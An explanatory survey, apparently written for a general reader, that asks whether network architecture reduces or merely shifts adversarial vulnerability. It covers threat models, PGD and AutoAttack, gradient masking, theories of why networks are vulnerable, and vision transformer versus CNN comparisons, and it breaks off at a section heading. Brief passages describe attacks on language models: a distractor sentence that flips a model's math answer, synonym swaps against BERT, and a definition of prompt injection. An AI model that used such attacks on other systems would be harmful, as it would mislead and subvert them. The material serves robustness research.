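# Does network architecture change adversarial vulnerability or only shift it?

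## What is adversarial vulnerability, and how could architecture affect it?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on example data. The architecture, which people choose before training, determines which operations the network performs on its input, in what order, and how many weights it has. Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a trained network to fail on inputs that an attacker has altered. Architecture and training both shape what a network computes, so either could cause this vulnerability, and separating their effects takes some care.

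### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The best-known one began as a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network, classified correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value by .007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction they calculated would increase the network's error. People cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). Random changes of the same size do far less, because their effects mostly cancel out.

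For text, take a probability puzzle. Someone flips a fair coin 12 times and the first two flips come up heads; what is the chance of at least 10 heads in all? The answer is 7/128, and the language model DeepSeek V3 got it right. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, then appended a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the model answered 7/32. (The cat sentence is a weak attack by itself. It did not raise the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, although an attacker who could try three such additions raised that rate from 1.5% to 4.5%.)

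An adversarial example must keep the same right answer as the original. This is easy with small changes to pixels but hard with text, where one word can change the meaning. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) swapped words in movie reviews for near-synonyms. The swaps cut the accuracy of BERT, an early language model from Google, from 86.0% to 11.5% at judging whether a review was positive. Human judges found the altered sentences similar in meaning to the originals. But in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people check the word swaps of four such attacks and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks had changed the meaning. If they are right, most of those successes were not adversarial examples.

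### Threat models and robust accuracy

A network's vulnerability can only be judged against a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. A black-box attacker can also build adversarial examples on another model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they fool the target too. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume a white-box attacker, since nobody should count on a defense's design staying secret.

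The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the threat model allows. For images it is usually a cap on the change to each pixel value, called an ℓ∞ budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. Other budgets cap a total over the whole image, either the sum of the sizes of the changes (ℓ1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (ℓ2), and these let an attacker change a few pixels by a large amount. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

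Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run the strongest attack they have and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. Every published figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

Robust accuracy means little without the attack budget. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, attacked two ordinary ImageNet classifiers that each got about 77% of unaltered images right. The architectures appeared to differ at a budget of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, where ResNet-50 kept 17.8% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 22.1%, but both scored zero at 4/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment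 Studies*, showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to a small group of people and estimated that about a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label, so a perfect score at 8/255 is probably out of reach.

Language models have no agreed budget of this kind, and the attacker often wants something other than a wrong label, such as forbidden instructions. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. Researchers usually measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behavior.

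### Training against attacks, and testing with them

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples that an attack generates against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

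Here x is an image drawn from the data 𝒟, y is its correct label, θ are the network's weights, and δ is a change from the set 𝒮 that the budget allows. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the average of that worst-case loss low. Mądry and colleagues point out that, for a fixed 𝒮, the lowest achievable average depends on the architecture. That is the formal reason to think design could matter, but it doesn't show which designs are better or whether training will find the best weights for any of them.

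They used projected gradient descent (PGD) on the inner problem. The gradient lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased.

1. Start from the image plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge, and return to step 2.

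On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against seven rounds of this attack, with steps of two brightness levels and a budget of eight. The network reached 45.8% robust accuracy under a twenty-round attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. This kind of training also takes much more computation, because every step includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-round attack makes each step take about nine times as much. By 2024 they had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 74%, using far more computation and data.

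PGD can fail without the tester noticing, for example because the step size is bad or the loss goes flat. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but it can make the gradient of the usual loss round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to prevent such failures. It is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that rescaling doesn't affect. Another searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. The last, Square Attack, works by querying the model and uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce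 and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. They offered it as a minimum test for new defenses and said explicitly that it isn't a definitive one.

### The parts in dispute

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so each output depends on a small neighborhood of pixels. Bai and colleagues recount that some early comparisons blamed this operation for weak robustness. Transformers rely mainly on attention, which lets every position draw on every other in proportions that the network computes for each input. Attention might help a network discount a region that an attacker has tampered with, or it might spread the effects of the tampering to every position.

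An activation function is a simple curve that the network applies to each intermediate number. Examples are ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and GELU, a smooth curve with a similar shape. ReLU's sharp corner may degrade the gradients that adversarial training depends on. Normalization rescales the intermediate numbers to a standard average and spread, either across a batch of images (batch normalization) or within a single input (layer normalization). With batch normalization, how the network processes an image during training depends on the other images in the batch, which can cause problems when the batch mixes clean and adversarial images.

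Vision transformers start by cutting an image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turning each patch into one list of numbers. How a network divides the image could affect how much of a small pixel change reaches the later layers. Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can exploit this by misspelling a word so that a person still reads it easily but the model receives quite different tokens.

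Finally, size is the number of weights, which designers can increase by adding layers or widening them. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every image.

### Lower, shifted or hidden

If a new architecture beats an old one on a standard test of robust accuracy, it may actually be less vulnerable. It may instead have shifted the vulnerability, lowering it for one kind of attack while leaving it unchanged or raising it for another. Or the adversarial examples may still exist but gradient attacks no longer find them, which is called gradient masking.

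Masking needs no bad intent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace it to operations with no usable gradient (rounding is the simplest), to randomness, and to very long chains of computation in which the gradient dies out or explodes. They list five warning signs:

- one-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones
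- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate

The results for Mądry and colleagues' network are healthy. Its accuracy fell from 56.1% under a one-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy was 64.2% on adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy, so these were less effective than seven-step examples made on the network itself.

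Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the checklist's five signs miss some cases of masking, so a defense can pass the checklist and still mask its gradients. The better test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Against rounding, for example, the attacker can run the network as it is but compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. Many defenses that had looked strong have failed such tests.

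To reveal a shift, testers have to change the kind of attack, because even a good adaptive attack within the same budget will miss it. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves, for a simple statistical model of the data, that robustness to one kind of change must trade off against robustness to another, and it reports similar trade-offs in trained networks. The strictest measurement is robust accuracy against a union of attacks, where an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every kind of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports 47.0% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, up from 40.6% for earlier methods. A union score can still hide a shift if one weakness shrinks while another grows, so the separate scores matter too.

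| What the new design did | Standard test | Adaptive attack, same budget | Other kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered vulnerability | Score rises | Gain remains | Scores rise as well |
| Shifted it | Score rises | Gain remains | Some scores stay put or fall |
| Hid it | Score rises | Gain disappears | Hard to interpret until the attacks work |

The top row is always provisional, because someone may yet find a stronger attack or a kind that nobody tried.

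### Matched comparisons

These measurements can't isolate the effect of architecture if the two networks also differ in other ways. Bai and colleagues criticized earlier work for comparing ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, with ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The training recipes also differed. A recipe is everything about training except the network's design: data, length, optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), and augmentation (random alterations of the training images, such as blending two pictures). A matched comparison holds size, data and recipe equal, or gives each network its own best recipe at equal compute.

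These two controls can give different results. Bai and colleagues ran adversarial training at 4/255 on ResNet-50 and on DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, and tested both with 100 rounds of PGD. With the usual recipe for convolutional networks, DeiT-S kept 31.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 32.26%. With a recipe adapted to transformers, DeiT-S rose to 40.32%, eight points above ResNet-50's result, but the transformer's optimizer made ResNet-50's training collapse. Using the same recipe for both therefore gives either a near tie or a large lead for DeiT-S, depending on the recipe. ResNet-50 matched DeiT-S after it was given the transformer's activation function, which Bai and colleagues describe as borrowing from the transformer's recipe, although it is a change to the design. Later results also vary with the training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*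 (2026) cites one study in which transformers with standard training did not necessarily beat convolutional networks under attack, and another in which a training method designed for transformers put them ahead.

Training both networks with the same recipe shows only what happens when a designer swaps one part and changes nothing else. The weakness of this comparison is that the recipe was tuned for one of the networks. Even closely related networks can do best with different recipes. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) reports that a recipe developed for ResNet-50 gave the deeper ResNet-152 an ordinary accuracy of 81.8%, and that a little more regularization (restraint on overfitting) raised it to 82.4%. The same doubt applies to *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (November 2026), which found that every adversarial training method it tested did worse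 on the transformer ViT-B/16 and attributed this to noisy gradients in the architecture. That may be right, but methods that suit convolutional networks better would produce the same pattern.

Comparing designs using the best training recipe for each is closer to what a builder wants to know, but "best" means the best anyone has found, and people have not searched equally hard for every design. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tuned the settings separately for each combination of pre-trained network and training method, whereas earlier benchmarks had used one group of settings throughout. It trained the networks against per-pixel attacks, then also tested them on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and on ordinary image damage such as blur. Convolutional networks with supervised pre-training on large datasets often performed best, at least among networks of 5 to 90 million weights that start from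 pre-training and have little new data to learn from.

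## Why have all architectures tried so far been vulnerable?

With ordinary training, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S both fell to zero accuracy under perturbations of 4/255, although they process images very differently. This suggests that their vulnerability has a common cause. Researchers have proposed several, which differ greatly in how much changing the architecture could help.

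### Small changes that add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two classes according to whether the total, the score, exceeds a threshold. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε does best to raise the pixels with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. The score then moves by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

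where w_i are the weights and d is the input dimension, meaning how many numbers the image contains. Suppose the weights all have the same size and their squares add up to 1. Each weight then has size 1/√d, and the attack moves the score by ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so d is 3,072 and a budget of 8/255 moves the score by about 1.7. For an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and half that budget moves the score by about 6.1. An attacker who chose the direction of every change by flipping a coin would typically move the score by only ε, which is 55 times less for CIFAR-10 and 388 times less for ImageNet.

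Whether 1.7 is large depends on how much the score varies between images. Suppose pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If they varied independently, the score would also have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the attack's effect would be much larger than that. But neighboring pixels usually have similar values. If all the pixels rose and fell together, a classifier with equal positive weights, which just measures brightness, would have scores with a standard deviation of about 11 on CIFAR-10, and the same attack would rarely matter. So high dimension hurts a classifier only if its evidence adds up across pixels more slowly than the attacker's changes do.

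Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model like this one to argue that vulnerability grows in proportion to the input dimension d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this to √d, because individual weights shrink as the number of inputs grows, and extended the argument to deep networks. An attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can raise the loss by up to about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, this sum grows like √d for any stack of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU.

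The network's layout doesn't affect the size of the gradient at initialization. The gradient for one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Extra connections add paths, but the standard random initialization gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, so the weights shrink by just enough to cancel the growth in paths.

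The proof assumes that the weights average zero, are independent between layers, and are uncorrelated within a neuron. It also assumes that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights, and that every pixel has a similar set of paths to the output. Training breaks some of these assumptions. So do residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output in networks such as ResNet-50. The theorem also doesn't cover attention, because attention mixes positions in proportions that depend on the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average pooling, which replaces a group of neighboring values with their average, makes gradients smaller than the theorem predicts, so design matters somewhat even here.

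To see whether the pattern holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. The gradients still grew like √d and the larger images were easier to attack, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect and removed it at about the point where accuracy began to fall. The attacks in this test could change a pixel by only 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one brightness level, so it's unclear how much of this applies to attacks of 8/255. On real photographs in 12 classes, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at full resolution than on shrunken copies, so high resolution is not a handicap in itself.

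### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it helps to predict the label. It is robust if it stays useful after the attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

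$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. An example might be a faint texture that occurs more often in pictures of cats but can be erased or faked by a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use such features wherever they help.

In their main experiment, they slightly altered each image in the CIFAR-10 training set so that an ordinary network assigned it to a false class they had picked, then labeled it with that class. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. The training labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network got 63.3% of the test images right when they had picked the false classes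 at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a cat. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%.

The 43.7% result is more telling. With random labels, a little evidence about the visible object can leak into the new label and help the network. With the fixed rule, everything that looks like a dog to a person points to the wrong answer, so the network can only have succeeded by learning real information about cats from the tiny alterations.

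In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. For each original training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until that network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with fairly good robust accuracy on the original test set, even when its architecture differed from that of the adversarially trained network. They conclude that vulnerability doesn't stem from a particular class of model or method of training.

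A network's design may still affect which brittle patterns it picks up, even if the data supplies them. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained five architectures on images that had been altered with a ResNet-50 and relabeled. Some learned much more from these images than others, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that learned most.

Some adversarial examples don't seem to involve such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Changing the architecture could plausibly remove some of these bugs, or just move them.

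### Too few weights for a smooth fit

Another explanation concerns size. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower limit on how steep a network must be if it fits noisy data closely. As Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, restates it, up to constants and logarithms,

$$L \gtrsim \tau\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

n is the number of training examples, d is the input dimension and p is the number of weights. L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If L is small, the network's output can't change abruptly. The labels contain some noise, and τ is how far the network's average error lies below the noise level, which is possible only if the network has memorized part of the noise.

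The law assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. The proof uses this to show that a smooth function chosen before anyone sees the data has a chance of at most about exp(−τ²nd/L²), ignoring constants, of fitting the noise in n labels. A network with p weights can produce roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is at most the number of functions times the chance for each, so for one to fit, p must be at least about τ²nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

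This argument doesn't depend on how the weights connect. Doubling the number of weights lowers the limit by a factor of √2, and a network whose steepness stays constant as the problem grows needs about nd weights, while memorization needs only about n. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, nd is about 150 million. For ImageNet it is about 190 billion, thousands of times the size of ResNet-50. These figures shouldn't be read as real requirements, because the law leaves out constants and because neighboring pixels are so often similar that images vary in far fewer than d ways. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption about the data and proves a weaker limit of order √(n/p), which doesn't grow with d.

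*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) shows that for networks with one hidden layer and an activation made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, the limit on robustness depends on how many distinct creases the network's function has. The same formula covers convolutional layers, repeated weights and compressed layers, so the layout matters little in this case. Depth can matter, though. Bubeck and Sellke's proof of the law requires a cap on the size of the weights, and they constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law.

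The law gives only a minimum steepness, and a network can be much steeper. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) compared two simplified models. The first is a random-features model, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer is trained. They proved that this model isn't robust at any size, for a wide class of activation functions and inputs of high enough dimension. The second model approximates a two-layer network in which all the weights are trained but stay close to their starting values. With an activation function that gives the same output for a number and its negative, this model becomes robust once p reaches the required size. So two networks with the same number of weights can differ greatly in robustness, depending partly on the activation function and on which layers are trained.

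L is also an imperfect guide to robust accuracy, because it is the steepest slope anywhere, while an attacker needs a steep slope near the image being attacked. Bombari and colleagues therefore measured the slope at test inputs.

### Features that share directions

The most recent explanation starts from how networks seem to store concepts. The numbers inside a layer form a list h, and many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of such lists. A layer with m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more features than that if it lets their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. To read off feature j, the network measures how far h points along that feature's direction v_j:

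$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Here a_i is the amount of feature i present, and the sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary image activates few features, so the interference stays small. An attacker can change many features slightly at once, each in the direction that raises the score of the same wrong answer, as with the pixels in the linear example.

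*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that a very small network became more vulnerable as it stored more features per dimension, but leaves open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using an artificial task where they could compute the correct answer for any altered input. Each input lists evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the input into m internal numbers before classifying it.

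When the network had as many internal numbers as classes, the classes' directions were at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell as more classes shared the same internal numbers. With two internal numbers, it was 75.8% for four classes, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With five internal numbers and the same ratios of classes to internal numbers, it was 87.2%, 59.0% and 33.5%, so extra width helped even when the number of classes grew in proportion.

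They then put a similar bottleneck just before the final layer of three image classifiers: a vision transformer, a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which exchanges information between patches through fully connected layers instead of attention. An attack that turns a truck into a car may also lower the score for "horse" and raise the one for "ship". Stevinson and colleagues checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlations between prediction and attack were:

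| Network | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The same mechanism seems to operate in three different designs, and more strongly where the bottleneck is tighter. But widening the vision transformer's bottleneck from m = 2 to m = 10 only raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 13.8% at a budget of 2/255, even though the average overlap between class directions fell by four fifths. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose much more, from 50.2% to 77.2%, which Stevinson and colleagues take as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The results also suggest that overlap in the last layer is a better guide to the form an attack takes than to whether it succeeds. Interference in earlier layers, which the wider bottleneck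 did nothing to relieve, might account for the remaining vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues argue only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is the sole cause.

Training also affects the crowding. Without any added bottleneck, increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

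Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training also affects superposition, making small artificial networks store fewer features per dimension. For ResNet-18, their evidence was indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to split a layer's activity into separate features, and these reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately. That is consistent with less superposition, but they could not adjust superposition in a real network to test whether robustness changed as a result.

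### What is left for architecture to do

All four explanations leave a designer something to try. Changing the pooling and how the network handles its input could help evidence add up across pixels faster than an attacker's changes do. A network could be designed to pick up faint textures more slowly. Adding weights lowers the limit that Bubeck and Sellke proved, and a good choice of activation may bring a network closer to that limit. Making the network wider could reduce interference if it doesn't fill the new space with new features.

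The input dimension and the patterns in the data probably both matter, because neither easily explains the evidence alone. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks became more vulnerable when pixels were copied, which increases the input dimension but adds no new patterns to an image. Ilyas and colleagues kept the input dimension the same and got a much more robust network from ordinary training just by changing the images.

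The disagreement over the relabeled images affects whether a different architecture could remove the vulnerability. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a brittle pattern is brittle for every network that uses it, and the only remedy is to stop using it and give up some accuracy. Gorton and Lewis think the alterations worked as training data because they activated interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Stevinson and colleagues likewise hold that the same feature can be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and brittle in one that doesn't. In that case, a network with room for more separate directions could keep the feature without the vulnerability. The results on the artificial task support this view, but the vision transformer's flat results look more like what Ilyas and colleagues would expect.

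The explanations also differ on what happens as networks grow, and measured scaling curves can help settle the question. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, larger networks can be smoother, but training won't necessarily make them so. Under Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem, network size doesn't affect vulnerability before training. If superposition is the cause, the effect of size depends on whether the number of features grows as fast as the network's capacity to represent them. Stevinson and colleagues suspect that it roughly does in large networks.

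## Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks when training is matched?

Researchers have compared the adversarial robustness of vision transformers and convolutional networks since 2021. The lead has switched between them several times, usually because someone found a better way to train one of them. The most carefully matched comparisons show modest gaps that don't consistently favor either family.

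### The 2021 claims

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on twenty public ImageNet classifiers, none of them adversarially trained. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, the transformer ViT-S/16 (a small model with patches 16 pixels wide) kept 48.1% accuracy. A version of ResNet-50 kept 13.2%, and no convolutional network kept more than 21.6%. At 0.003, ViT-S/16 kept 6.0% and the ResNet-50 kept 0.2%. At 0.01, still below the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, every model was at or near zero.

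Shao and colleagues attributed the transformers' lead to the kind of image features each family relies on. Any change to an image is a sum of waves, some broad and smooth, others alternating rapidly from pixel to pixel. They computed PGD perturbations and then kept only the rapid waves or only the smooth ones. At a budget of 0.01, rapid waves alone left ViT-B/16 with 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet-50 with 3.3%, while smooth waves alone left them with 55.8% and 59.0%. So the transformer's advantage lay in resisting fine-grained changes. Because the filtering came after the attack, an attacker who planned for the filter would probably do better, and the figures for smooth waves may be too high. However, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, reports that changing the phase of the waves, meaning where their crests fall, hurts transformers more than ResNets.

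Shao and colleagues also compared guarantees of robustness, which no stronger attack can overturn. Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes a majority vote. A clear enough majority proves, with high probability, that no ℓ2 change below a certain size could alter the result. At a radius of 0.5, ViT-S/16 gave correct answers with this guarantee on 39.7% of images, and ResNet-50 did so on 26.8%. But each classifier relied on a second network to remove the noise first, and this worked less well for ResNet-50. Even without an attack, accuracy on noisy images was 64.8% for the transformer and 47.8% for ResNet-50, so the difference in guarantees may have little to do with resistance to attacks.

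In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) allowed changes of one brightness level and found more mixed results. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially against eight-step PGD. Among networks pre-trained on about 13 million images, ResNets did better against a one-step attack and transformers did better against PGD. Perturbations made on one family barely affected the other. Those made on transformers lowered ResNet accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and those made on ResNets lowered transformer accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Shao and colleagues, who allowed much larger changes, found that one-step adversarial examples made on transformers fooled convolutional networks fairly often, but those made on convolutional networks seldom fooled transformers.

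Poor transfer of attacks between the two families can help with defense. Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and Marten van Dijk also tested transformers in 2021 and, according to Shao and colleagues, found that a simple combination of both families held up well against black-box attacks. This is a reason to combine the two architectures, but doing so doesn't make either one more robust against an attacker who has its weights.

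The comparisons were unequal. Shao and colleagues' three main transformers had 49 to 304 million weights and were pre-trained on 14 million images, while the ResNet-50 had 25 million weights and was trained only on ImageNet. But two convolutional networks pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images were no more robust than the others, at 6.5% and 8.1%. And DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights and no extra data, kept 48.9% under PGD at the smallest budget, against 28.2% for the ResNet-50. So neither size nor pre-training can account for the whole lead, which leaves the architecture and the rest of the training recipe as possible causes. Size is less of a concern in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' comparison, which covered ResNets from 23 million to 965 million weights. But they used networks already trained for two earlier papers, one on transformers and one on ResNets, and didn't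 set the training recipes themselves.

Shao and colleagues defended their choice in a later version of the paper, arguing that a single recipe could favor some networks and that it is fairer to test each one as its designers tuned it. This argument is reasonable, but the designers had tuned for ordinary accuracy, and a recipe that is excellent for accuracy can still affect robustness in ways nobody checked.

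### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

Bai and colleagues trained both networks themselves for 100 epochs (passes through ImageNet) and dropped some of DeiT-S's usual augmentation, which made the two equally accurate on unaltered images. DeiT-S then led by 4.3 points at the smallest budget, compared with about 20 between the public versions. The attacks and test images differed, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but most of the original lead seems to have come from training. Both networks scored zero at 4/255, so any advantage at that budget would have to come from adversarial training.

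DeiT-S at first failed to learn under adversarial training, ending with about 4% accuracy against a five-step PGD attack. Bai and colleagues attributed this to its augmentation, which heavily distorts and blends the training images and made them too hard to learn from once the attack was added. Increasing the distortion gradually over the first ten epochs raised accuracy to about 44%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, DeiT-S then had 35.50% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 26.41%, which appears to be a clear advantage for the transformer.

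They next tried to give ResNet-50 the transformer's advantages one at a time. Its training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimizer, and became unstable with the heavy augmentation. DeiT-S trained stably with ResNet-50's optimizer (plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) and light augmentation, but its accuracy against PGD fell by 8.4 points. Switching ResNet-50 from ReLU to GELU did help, raising its robust accuracy to 35.51%.

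Bai and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can match transformers if they adopt the transformers' training recipes. But GELU, which they count as part of the recipe, is part of the architecture, and the actual training changes made ResNet-50 worse. Switching to GELU was a small design change that added no weights yet gained nine points, which shows that architecture can matter a good deal. The experiment also shows that this transformer's lead didn't depend on attention. The near-perfect tie shouldn't be taken too literally, because the two networks still had different optimizers and augmentation, and later work showed that neither recipe was the best available.

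Training does explain the gap for another kind of attack, in which the attacker pastes four textured patches onto the image, covering at most a tenth of it. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the difference came from CutMix, an augmentation in DeiT-S's recipe that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so the network has to cope with foreign patches during training. Adding CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%. Using all three of the transformer's augmentations raised it to 48.6%, less than a point above DeiT-S. The best combination, CutMix with random distortions, raised it to 52.4%, and this version of ResNet-50 still beat DeiT-S by 5.6 points when the attacker used ten patches.

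### Better recipes for transformers

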